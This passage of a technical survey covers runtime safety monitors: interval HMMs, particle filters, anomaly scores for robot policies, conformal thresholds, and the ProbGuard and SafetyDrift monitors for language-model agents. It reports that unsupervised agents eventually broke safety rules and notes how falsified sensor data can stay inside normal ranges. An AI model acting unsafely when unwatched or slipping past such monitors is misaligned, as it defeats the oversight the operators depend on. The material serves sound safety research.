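and the same formula gives the upper bound. Suppose an interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 with a strength of 10. If the system makes the transition on 20 of 100 visits, the interval shrinks to between 0.19 and 0.26. If it makes the transition on one of five visits, the interval shrinks only to between 0.13 and 0.67. When new data contradict the old interval, the learner uses a lower strength, so the old bounds count for less.

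The monitor calculates the risk as the highest value that any combination of probabilities within the intervals can produce. If the true HMM is one of those combinations, this value is at least as high as its risk. An unknown value within an interval is similar to a choice without a known probability, so the monitor can convert the model into a Markov decision process and unroll it along the trace. Skurka and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time.

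The guarantee depends on the intervals containing the true probabilities. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to these probabilities as the amount of data approaches infinity, but an interval learned from finite data may still exclude the true value. In the example above, 20 transitions in 100 visits could easily occur if the true probability were 0.15 or 0.27, and both values are outside the learned interval. As long as the data agree with the interval, its width is roughly inversely proportional to the number of visits, while the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

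More data helps most in states that the system rarely visits. The learner therefore calculates the lowest and highest risk for sample traces, and collects more runs around traces where the two are far apart. On one robot model with some variables left out, this targeted sampling reached the same accuracy with about two thirds of the data. On an airport model, it made little difference.

Skurka and colleagues compared their interval monitor with two *model-free* monitors, which learn to predict risk directly from readings. One used regression, and the other used a neural network from *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) with a statistical check on its errors. On the smaller models, the interval monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor at every threshold, except on a simplified snakes-and-ladders game, and raised only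 slightly more false alarms. Both model-free monitors were much less accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the interval monitor, because it received the list of states and transitions and because the neural method was designed for systems without random behaviour.

On one robot model, an ordinary HMM learned from data underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, mostly by small amounts, while the interval model almost never did. In a model built to contain very rare situations, the ordinary HMM sometimes gave a low estimate for a high risk because its training data contained too few examples of those situations.

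This caution requires more computing time. On the robot model with 2,161 states, one risk estimate took 20 ms with the interval version of the HMM, compared with 1.8 ms with an ordinary HMM, 1.6 ms with the neural network and 0.003 ms with regression. All four times would fit within the car monitor's 100 ms period.

The method did not work well on the largest models. Every learned monitor, including the model-free ones, gave risk estimates far from the ideal on an airport model with 10,760 states and on a simplified version of a larger one. Learning the full version of the larger model, with 21,520 states, did not finish in 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that the learner stopped collecting data too early and that violations were too rare in the training runs.

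### Sampling the present and the future

If the state space is too large for a probability per state, a monitor can represent its belief by a set of *particles*, each of which is one possible state. The share of particles in a state stands for its probability. Bartocci and Grosu describe the three steps of a *particle filter*:

1. Move each particle to a random successor, according to the model's probabilities.
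2. Give each particle a weight equal to the probability of the new reading in its state.
3. Draw a new set of particles at random, in proportion to the weights.

With 1,000 particles in the leak example, about 20 have a leak after the first move. After an odd reading, the third step raises this to about 196, which matches the exact probability of 0.196. With only 50 particles, there is a 37% chance that none has a leak after the first move. The filter would then report a risk of 0.001 after the odd reading. Using more particles reduces such errors but takes more time and memory. The monitor needs more particles after long gaps in the trace because they spread out over more states.

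The monitor can estimate the probability of a future violation in the same way, by simulating each particle forward to the horizon with random events and calculating the share of simulations that end in a violation. This works with almost any simulator, including one too complicated for exact calculation.

Simulation measures large risks well but small ones poorly. A hundred simulations are usually enough to tell a risk of 0.10 from one of 0.38. If the true risk is one in 10,000, however, N simulations contain no violation with probability 0.9999^N, so the monitor needs about 30,000 simulations for a 95% chance of at least one violation. Estimating the risk with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million. If each simulation takes 10 microseconds, the car's monitor can run 10,000 per period, and in 37% of periods none of them will contain a violation. A million simulations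 would take 10 s.

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulations needed by making rare events more frequent. If simulated leaks start ten times as often as real ones, the monitor gives each correspondingly less weight when it calculates the risk. Skurka and colleagues point out that the simulator must generate the rare events at a known, higher probability.

### Predicting where an aircraft will go

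Reachability analysis can replace many of the simulations. A monitor can measure a vehicle's position and speed but often not its steering or throttle. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) describes a method that assigns a probability to each possible input and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as noisy measurements arrive. The method then uses reachable sets calculated in advance to find where each input could take the vehicle.

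Suppose a drone's recent positions make straight flight 90% likely and a left turn 10% likely, and only the reachable set for the left turn touches a mast. The probability of a collision is then at most 10%. The monitor doesn't have to simulate individual flights within each reachable set.

This bound is only as reliable as the 10% estimate. Cairoli and colleagues note that this approach gives certified bounds for the reachable sets but does not guarantee that the estimation step is correct. If the pilot usually turns left at this point, the prior probabilities are wrong and the calculated risk can be too low.

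Sankaranarayanan's slides, *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, show the method applied to 45 minutes of drone flight over eastern Colorado, predicting 4 s and 6 s ahead. Extrapolating the current controls becomes less useful over longer periods because the pilot can change course, so a later method estimates the aircraft's goal, such as reaching a certain place while avoiding a mountain. Sankaranarayanan reports better accuracy over longer periods, but the method uses a simplified model of motion and can express only a limited range of goals.

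An aircraft with a high probability of collision may not need intervention yet, because it may still be able to turn away. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems*, Yoon, Chou and colleagues (2019) calculate whether any sequence of control inputs would keep the system safe with high enough probability over the horizon. If none would, the system is in the probabilistic counterpart of an unrecoverable state. Their algorithm runs in real time for linear systems with random disturbances, and they used it to keep drones out of forbidden airspace.

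### Software agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model chooses its next action based on instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. Its full state rarely repeats, so a monitor can't estimate transition probabilities by counting how often one state follows another. The monitor first has to reduce the state to a few facts that matter for safety.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, defines abstract states using *predicates*, statements that are either true or false. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Three predicates allow at most eight abstract states, and the designer removes any impossible ones.

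Before deployment, ProbGuard records runs of the agent and counts the transitions between abstract states. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "in the kitchen, stove on", a frequency of about 17%. The result is a *Markov chain*, which is like an HMM except that the monitor can see the current state. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition the designer allows, so that a possible transition missing from the data isn't treated as impossible. If a state has four allowed successors, one that never occurred in 184 visits gets a probability of 1/188.

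During operation, ProbGuard repeats three steps:

1. Evaluate the predicates to find the current abstract state.
2. Calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from that state onwards.
3. Intervene if this probability is below a threshold.

For a language model agent, an intervention can stop the task or add a warning to the prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the predicted dangerous transition, but the agent still chooses what to do next. Calculating the probability at every step took 430 ms on average. With a precomputed table of results, the monitor needed less than 50 ms for models with up to 32 states.

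Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The threshold in the table is the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
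| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warning it at 0.9 led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. Safety and task completion therefore depended on the response to an alarm as well as on the prediction.

ProbGuard doesn't depend on how the agent makes decisions, so Wang and colleagues also tested it on Apollo, a driving system that uses neural networks but no language model. In seven simulated scenarios, it always warned before the violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in a separate set of safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 s and 15.84 s before the violation, three of them less than 1 s before. The longest warning, 38.66 s, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false alarm rate was 100%, the same as for a monitor that always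 raises the alarm.

Wang and colleagues used only 30 runs per task or scenario. They calculated that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. Driving would take between 185 and 1,016 runs, but only if the monitor stopped adding one to the transition counts, which would give transitions missing from the data a probability of zero.

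Even unlimited data would not correct a poor abstraction. The three stove predicates have the same values one minute after the robot leaves the kitchen as they do after nine. The Markov chain therefore gives the same risk at both times, although the robot has far less of its ten minutes left to return in the second case. For driving rules with deadlines, ProbGuard solves this problem by adding a countdown to the state, but this increases the number of states.

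*SafetyDrift* (2026) represents a software agent's state by which data it has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. This covers tasks whose steps each look reasonable alone, such as searching customer records for feedback and then sharing a summary with the team. The study found sharp "points of no return" in only some types of task, so a monitor trained on one type may warn too late on another.

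*SafetyDrift* also reports that all the agents in its experiments eventually committed a violation if left unsupervised. The probability of an eventual violation is a weak basis for an alarm. An agent with a 1% chance of a violation at every step is certain to commit one if it runs forever, but has only an 18% chance of doing so in the next 20 steps. To distinguish dangerous states from ordinary ones, the monitor needs a finite horizon or a model in which tasks can end safely.

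## Detecting states unlike those of normal operation

Every search and risk estimate described so far depends on a specification of what to avoid. Engineers often can't write one for a robot that folds towels or a program with thousands of internal variables, but they can record the system while it works properly. A monitor can then look for unfamiliar states, which are far from anything in the recordings:

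1. Record runs in which nothing goes wrong.
2. Choose *features*, the numbers that will describe each state. For the car they might be speed and gap, and for a program its memory use.
3. Describe the region that the recorded features occupy.
4. During operation, measure how far each new state is from that region, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The simplest way to describe the region is to give a range for each feature, but like the boxes in set-based estimation, these ranges don't capture how the features are related. Suppose the recordings contain speeds from 20 to 35 m/s and gaps from 30 to 150 m, but at 35 m/s the car always kept at least 80 m from the obstacle. A gap of 30 m at 35 m/s would still fall within both ranges, although no recording contains a similar state and the car would need 77 m to stop. The features also need a common scale, because a difference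 of 5 m/s in speed may be far more unusual than a difference of 5 m in the gap.

### Testing the error of a prediction

If a model predicts the next reading, the monitor can use the difference between the reading and the prediction, called the *residual*, as its feature. Residuals stay close to zero while the predictions are accurate, so the same threshold can work at walking pace and at motorway speed.

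Suppose the measured gap differs from the prediction by 1.0 m and the measured speed by 0.5 m/s. In normal operation these residuals have variances of 0.25 and 0.04, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s. Dividing each squared residual by its variance puts both on the same scale:

1.0²/0.25 + 0.5²/0.04 = 4 + 6.25 = 10.25.

If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, this squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.21 only 1% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm at the 99% limit. Neither residual would have triggered an alarm alone, since they are 2 and 2.5 standard deviations from zero and the 99% limit for a single residual is 2.58.

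For residuals that vary together, the general formula is

d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r,

where r is the list of residuals and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances. If the two residuals have a correlation of 0.8, the values above give only 6.25, because errors of the same sign are normal. If the speed residual were −0.5 m/s instead, the result would be 50.7.

When noise is bounded, an inconsistent reading proves that something is wrong. A large residual is weaker evidence, because it is improbable but still possible in normal operation. About one normal reading in 100 exceeds the 99% limit by chance, which at ten readings a second causes a false alarm every 10 s on average.

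### Adding up small deviations

A small fault may never produce a large residual. NASA's *Run-time anomaly detection and mitigation in information-rich cyber-physical systems*, a project page for a 2016 research grant, warns that small anomalies can cascade through a system if nobody detects and isolates them in time. A *cumulative sum* detects a small deviation that persists. After each reading, the monitor calculates

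Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − a),

where zₖ is the latest residual in standard deviations and a is an allowance for normal variation. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. In normal operation z averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects deviations in the other direction.

Suppose the car's gap sensor slips out of alignment and reads 0.4 m (0.8 standard deviations) too high. The monitor compares each reading with a gap calculated from a map, using an allowance of 0.4 standard deviations and a limit of 5. The sum grows by about 0.4 per reading and passes the limit after about 12 readings, or 1.2 s. Without a fault, the sum would pass the limit by chance about once every 400 readings. A test that checks each reading separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 45 readings to detect the fault.

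The map lets the monitor detect the 0.4 m error in this example. If the monitor instead predicted each gap from the previous gap reading, the error would be in both the prediction and the new reading and would cancel.

### Clustering normal runs

Without a predictive model, a monitor can group the recordings into clusters that represent different ways of operating. NASA's Inductive Monitoring System, which dates from the early 2000s, stores each cluster as a box with a lower and an upper limit for every sensor value. It scores new data by their distance from the nearest box. For the car, one box could cover high speeds with long gaps and another could cover low speeds with shorter gaps, so a speed of 35 m/s with a gap of 30 m would fall outside both.

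Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, applied clustering to robot software in 2020. Their features describe how a program runs rather than where the robot is. One tool sampled processor time and memory use, a second (Memcheck) logged memory accesses, and a third (SignalSeer), which they wrote themselves, counted events such as machine instructions and writes to memory. The score of a new run is

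the smallest value, over all clusters, of (distance to the cluster's centre) / (average distance of its members to that centre).

A run 3 units from the centre of a tight cluster with an average distance of 2 scores 1.5. At the same distance from the centre of a looser cluster with an average of 6, it would score 0.5. Katz and colleagues treated any score above 1 as an anomaly. This limit is strict because a normal run can easily be farther from the centre than the average member of its cluster.

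They tested two simulated robots: Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot, and a research robot, for which they ran only the route planner. To provoke faults, they replaced values in recorded messages with extreme or invalid ones. They then compared the alarms with violations of safety rules they had written by hand from the documentation. The table also includes a check that detects only crashes.

| Monitor | Research robot: violations detected | Research robot: alarms without a violation | Fetch: violations detected | Fetch: alarms without a violation |
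|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time and memory use | 44% | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| Memcheck | 66% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| SignalSeer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Crashes only | 44% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Even the best tool missed half of the violations on Fetch. Katz and colleagues attribute this partly to the features, which record how the program executes but not the values it computes. For example, a joint can move too fast without changing the instruction count.

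Some apparent false alarms were real faults. In the research robot, Memcheck flagged runs with altered map data that broke none of the written rules. Katz and colleagues inspected these runs and found that the bad values could corrupt memory without causing a crash. The program could also break a rule while working as intended, since one rule required messages at 5 Hz and the program deliberately sent them at 1 Hz.

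The method scores a run only after it has finished, and Katz and colleagues recommend it for testing rather than deployment because the measuring tools can disturb the program's timing. Later detectors score a robot while it is working, using features from its camera images and planned movements.

### Scores for learned robot policies

Many robots now run a *policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Developers often train it to imitate recordings of people performing the task. The network converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar scenes. A monitor can measure distances between embeddings much as it would between states described by speeds and gaps.

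Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores that need only successful runs. Four of them are representative:

- *Random network distillation* (RND) uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce its output on data from successful runs. The difference between their outputs tends to be larger on unfamiliar data, because the second network has never practised on anything similar.
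- *logpZO*, their own method, trains a network to transform observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up far from zero, and the squared distance is the score.
- *PCA-kmeans* compresses the embeddings, groups them into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.
- *STAC* compares consecutive plans. A policy typically plans several steps ahead and replans before it has finished them, so two plans overlap, and a large disagreement between them suggests a problem.

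The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures average the results of the best-performing score in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

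The alarms often coincided with a visible mistake. In one run the score jumped as the square slipped from the gripper, so an alarm could stop the robot but not prevent the slip. On average, the best-performing scores triggered an alarm before a successful run would have finished, whereas STAC usually did so afterwards. STAC also took 1.45 s per step, compared with about 0.04 s for logpZO, because it generates 256 plans at each step.

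### Unfamiliar but harmless

Distance from successful runs measures how novel a state is, but a policy can often handle novel states. Xu and colleagues tested a real robot with a crumpled towel next to a spatula. In a second test, they gave it a green towel for a spill, though the training data contained only white and grey ones. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most scores became less accurate, and some raised an alarm on nearly every successful run. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting helped, but collecting those runs requires operating the robot there first. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures.

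This problem is worse for *vision-language-action models*, policies that follow written instructions and are supposed to handle new tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80–90% of runs on tasks from their training and in 30–60% of runs on new ones. A monitor that treated every new task as a failure would be wrong in 30–60% of the runs on new tasks.

*SAFE* therefore trains a small network on the policy's internal features from both successful and failed runs. The features of failing runs were similar across tasks, so the detector can learn to recognise failure on some tasks and detect it on others. In simulation, the detector gave a failed run on a new task a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time. RND and logpZO reached 66% and 71%, even though *SAFE* had adapted both to use the failed runs. A much simpler method, which compares the distances to the nearest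 successful and failed examples, reached 74%, so the policy's features already contain much of the information about failure.

The method in *SAFE* needs examples of failure. Its real-robot test used 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks. That many failures are acceptable when a robot is handling a toy pot, but not when a car is driving.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, avoid the need for examples of failures by adding a second condition for an alarm. Their system, FIPER, raises one only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about what to do. It measures uncertainty by generating many plans for the same situation and calculating how scattered they are. A robot that can pick up either of two blocks may produce two very different groups of plans without being uncertain, so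 FIPER uses *entropy*, which stays fairly low when the plans form a few tight groups, instead of variance, which would be high. FIPER sums both scores over a short time window, so a single odd image has little effect.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. They changed block sizes, target positions and other conditions to provoke failures. The table shows averages over the five tasks. Alarm times are measured from the start of a run, as a fraction of the maximum run length, so they don't show how long before the failure the alarm came.

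| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 61% | 0.09 |
| STAC | 68% | 0.42 |
| logpZO | 69% | 0.35 |
| FIPER, unfamiliar observations only | 67% | 0.18 |
| FIPER, uncertain plans only | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER, both | 78% | 0.30 |

PCA-kmeans raised alarms early because it also raised them on 76% of successful runs. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because Römer and colleagues chose each method's time window and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks.

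FIPER, which raises an alarm only when both signs are present, detected 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. When either sign was enough for an alarm, with the same type of threshold, it detected every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs. Even requiring both signs would be a nuisance on a reliable robot. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, FIPER would stop about nine of the ten failures and about 32 of the successes.

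### Familiar but about to fail

The opposite error is to miss an unrecoverable state because it is familiar, as with the toll barrier in the first section. Learned policies also fail in ordinary conditions. For example, a robot may reach for a cup in a scene like hundreds in its recordings and close the gripper a centimetre too early. FIPER's rule makes such failures harder to detect because it raises no alarm while the observations are familiar, however uncertain the plans are.

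In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to detect these failures by predicting the results of the next actions. They first train a detector on images from successful and failed runs. A second network uses the current image's embedding and the planned actions to predict the embedding after those actions. The detector scores both embeddings, and the monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

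The training labels are crude. Every image from a successful run has a risk label of 0, and in a failed run the label rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. An image halfway through a failed run is therefore labeled 0.5, whether the robot has already dropped the object or is still doing well. With this scheme nobody has to mark the moment of failure, but the resulting score isn't a probability of failure.

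Liu and colleagues tested older detectors alongside their own on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, with two vision-language-action models. OpenVLA completed 53.6% of its runs and π₀ 80.4%. In this table, the alarm time is a fraction of the run's length, and a missed failure counts as 1.

| Monitor | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: time of alarm | π₀: balanced accuracy | π₀: time of alarm |
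|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 53% | 0.81 | 86% | 0.45 |
| RND | 72% | 0.60 | 87% | 0.41 |
| FIPER | 81% | 0.81 | 87% | 0.52 |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 69% | 0.64 | 87% | 0.38 |
| ReAP | 77% | 0.33 | 87% | 0.40 |

The novelty score logpZO was useful for predicting failure with π₀ but barely better than guessing with OpenVLA on the same tasks, so how well novelty predicts failure depends on the policy as well as the task. The five detectors were almost equally accurate with π₀. With OpenVLA, FIPER was the most accurate but among the slowest to raise an alarm, while ReAP was a few points less accurate but raised alarms much earlier.

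Prediction contributed only part of ReAP's advantage. On a measure that combines accuracy and earliness, the detector of current images alone scored 0.671 with OpenVLA, above the best older method at 0.622, and adding prediction raised the score to 0.701. With π₀, the detector alone scored 0.750, slightly below the best older method at 0.758, and adding prediction raised the score to 0.780.

Other detectors also improve by combining scores that fail in different ways. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a score that detects failures early with a more accurate one, and only the combination was reliable across tasks. The early score worked particularly well when a robot kept retrying the same action, which can look normal at any single moment.

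*SAFECAST* (2026) found that detectors trained on failures, such as SAFE, can warn late or not at all when the robot meets images or instructions unlike those used to set their thresholds. It instead trains and calibrates the detector with deliberately altered scenes and instruction wording. This made detection more reliable, and altering both helped more than altering only one.

### Adding a check of the task

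Another way to address both kinds of error is to check whether the system achieves what it is supposed to. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that rightly stops for an animal on the road, even though its perception software has mistaken the animal for a pedestrian. Sharifi therefore trains a network to forecast a measure of safety, such as how far an aircraft will stray from the centre line, and the monitor raises an alarm if the forecast violates the limit.

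*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a similar aircraft, which uses a camera and a neural network to taxi along a runway. One set of recordings contained only normal runs from the start of the runway, so an aircraft that joined halfway along would be in an unfamiliar state even if it steered perfectly. The monitor checks safety and performance requirements written in temporal logic, a language for rules about how events may follow one another. If the active network fails a check, the monitor switches to another network that performs well in the current conditions, or to a conventional fallback if none does.

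For the car, the task-level check uses the braking distance. The slow car from the first section has a high novelty score because all its recordings came from motorways, but it passes this check, so the monitor can record the state for the engineers instead of braking.

The braking check needs only two numbers, but a rule such as "the gripper must not hold the object" is harder to check because it normally requires another network to recognise what the gripper is doing. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces that network with example images. The engineer supplies pictures of the condition, and the monitor treats the condition as true when the current image's embedding is close enough to that of one of the pictures. The engineer can then combine these conditions into rules using "always", "eventually"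 and "until".

In one example, the rule is that the robot must never grasp the object, and the distance limit is 0.409. Over four steps, the distance to the nearest example image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last value exceeds the limit just as the robot grasps the object, so the monitor reports a violation.

This monitor measures how close the scene is to a condition that an engineer has chosen, whereas a novelty score measures how far the scene is from everything normal. The monitor can therefore detect a forbidden action in a familiar scene without flagging a new towel, provided that the embedding separates the relevant conditions.

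Kapoor and colleagues compared monitors by F1 score, which is 1 only if a monitor has no false alarms and no misses. On three simulated robot tasks, their method averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 for logpZO and 0.751 for PCA-kmeans. It beat the better of the other two methods at stacking blocks (0.897 against 0.852), but logpZO was ahead at a pick-and-place task (0.992 against 0.961). To get these scores, their method used limits derived from recordings in which every moment had a correct label. A novelty detector doesn't need such labels.

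They also tested whether it could recognise the phases of a task in five recordings of real robots. It averaged 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a small general-purpose vision-language model that judged from each image whether the robot had completed the phase. It identified the correct order of phases in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, the phases looked too similar, and their embeddings overlapped.

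### Faulty and falsified sensor data

These methods can detect sensor faults that nobody anticipated, because they describe normal data instead of listing faults. A novelty score on single readings can detect a camera covered in mud or a temperature far outside its usual range, but not a sensor that has frozen on a normal value. If the car's gap sensor sticks at 60 m, each reading looks normal on its own, and only a comparison with the car's motion reveals the fault. At 20 m/s, the gap should shrink to 58 m after 0.1 s, so a reading of 60 m leaves a residual of 2 m. This is four standard deviations, and its square, 16, is well above the 9.21 limit used earlier.

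*ActFovea* (2026) makes this comparison with camera images. It uses the robot's joint measurements and recent commands to predict where the image should show movement, then checks whether the image is recent and has changed accordingly. When it can correct a disturbance, it constructs a repaired image and accepts the image only after checking the actions the policy would take in response. This raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late, and by 7.0 points when the robot's movements drifted from its commands.

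When old images arrive as if they were new, there is nothing reliable to repair. *ActFovea* then brings the robot to a controlled stop, as it did in every trial with frozen images. The alarm shows that the images disagree with the motion, but not whether a broken camera or a person caused this. Unlike a random fault, an adversary who knows the monitor may deliberately keep the effects of falsified data within the normal range.

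## Setting the alarm threshold and warning in time

A monitor that produces an anomaly score or a risk estimate needs a threshold for its alarm. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one causes misses and late warnings. If the score is a probability of harm, engineers can calculate the threshold, because responding is worthwhile when the probability times the severity of the harm exceeds the drawbacks of responding. For example, if unnecessary braking is a hundredth as bad as a collision, a car should brake at any risk above 0.01. A distance from recorded states is not a probability of harm, so engineers have to set its threshold from data.

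### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* gives a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose engineers will accept a false alarm in at most 5% of normal runs:

1. Record 199 normal runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score each run by the highest value the detector gives at any moment in it.
3. Sort the 199 scores from smallest to largest.
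4. Use the 190th as the threshold, and raise an alarm in operation as soon as the score exceeds it.

For k runs and a false alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the score at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, when the scores are ordered from lowest to highest. With 199 runs and a 5% false alarm rate, that position is 200 × 0.95 = 190.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes a new normal run from the 199 recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200 when all 200 scores are sorted from lowest to highest. The new run causes a false alarm only if its score exceeds the 190th recorded score, which puts it at rank 191 or above. The probability of that is 10/200, or 5%. Ties between scores can only lower it.

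This argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the 200 runs must be equally likely. Consecutive readings within a run aren't exchangeable, because each gap depends on the previous one, so the method uses a single score per run. The condition also fails if the detector was trained on the calibration runs, since it will tend to give them lower scores than new ones, or if the new runs last longer than the recorded ones, since a longer run has more chances to produce a high score.

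A false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 recorded normal runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer runs, the score needed for the threshold would rank above the highest one recorded, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

The 5% is also an average. The true false alarm rate of a threshold based on one set of 199 runs typically lies between about 2% and 8%, because the engineers may happen to record unusually smooth runs, for example. The rate can also vary between situations. If a fifth of all trips go through a tunnel, the monitor could average 5% by raising false alarms on a quarter of those trips and on none of the others.

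### Calibrating for misses

Setting a threshold from normal runs does not limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that ignored its input and produced random scores would still meet a 5% false alarm target, but it would detect only 5% of failures.

Setting a threshold that limits missed failures requires data from failed runs. Each run is represented by its highest anomaly score from the period when an alarm could still help. With 99 failed runs and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth smallest of these scores. A new failed run's score, ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it falls below the threshold with probability 5%.

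If the threshold from failed runs is at least as high as the one from normal runs, any value between them meets both targets. Otherwise no threshold does, and the engineers need a better score or must accept more false alarms or more missed failures. Exchangeability is also harder to achieve for failed runs, because engineers often provoke failures deliberately, as in the robot tests described earlier, and failures in operation may have other causes.

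### Predicting whether a rule will be broken

Calibration can also correct a forecast. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) predict whether a system will violate a rule written in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a language for rules about how measured quantities change over time. Each STL rule has a margin, which is positive if the system satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For the rule "stay at or above 750 m for the next 2 s", the margin is the lowest altitude in that period minus 750 m.

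Their *direct method* has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the rest of a run from its beginning.
2. For each calibration run, subtract the true margin from the predicted one. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Choose a correction C from these errors with the same ranking formula as before.
4. In operation, clear the run only if the predicted margin is greater than C.

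If C is 40 m and the network predicts a lowest altitude of 830 m, the corrected margin is 40 m and the monitor raises no alarm. If the network predicts 780 m, the corrected margin is −10 m and the monitor should raise an alarm.

With δ at 5%, the true margin falls more than C below the predicted one in at most 5% of runs. The calibration runs here are ordinary runs, which include violations at their natural rate, so the guarantee also limits misses, where the monitor clears a run that then violates the rule, to at most 5% of all runs. This limit is weak if violations are rare. If only 1% of runs violate the rule, even a monitor that cleared every run would meet the limit.

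Lindemann and colleagues tested the altitude rule on a simulated F-16 fighter, with 5,680 calibration runs and a δ of 5%. The error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor cleared satisfied the rule. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs for each. For a rule that limits how far the car may stray from the centre of the lane, the error stayed within C in 95 of 100 runs with each controller. The monitor wrongly cleared one run with the first controller and none with the second. They used the same neural network for a second rule, which required the car to recover promptly from large deviations, because the network predicts the car's movement and only the calibration depends on the rule.

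An *indirect method* can show which part of a rule is at risk, which the direct method can't. It bounds the error of each predicted state, then calculates the worst margin within those bounds. To keep the total probability of an error at 5% over 200 time steps, Lindemann and colleagues allow 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. They had enough runs for the aircraft but not for the cars. The indirect method was also more conservative than the direct one.

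Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, remove this division by the number of steps. They divide the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, then calibrate on each run's largest ratio. Each run then has one score covering all its steps, so 19 runs are again enough for a rate of 5%.

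### When conditions change

A monitor calibrated in summer may have a different false alarm rate in winter. Zhao and colleagues designed their method mainly to preserve the guarantee when conditions change by a limited amount. One of their measures of change is the *total variation distance* ε, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions.

If ε is 3%, an event with a probability of 2% during calibration has a probability of at most 5% in operation. Engineers can therefore calibrate for 2% to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%. With 199 normal runs, this moves the threshold from the 190th score to the 196th. If ε is 5% or more, no finite threshold can guarantee a rate at or below 5%.

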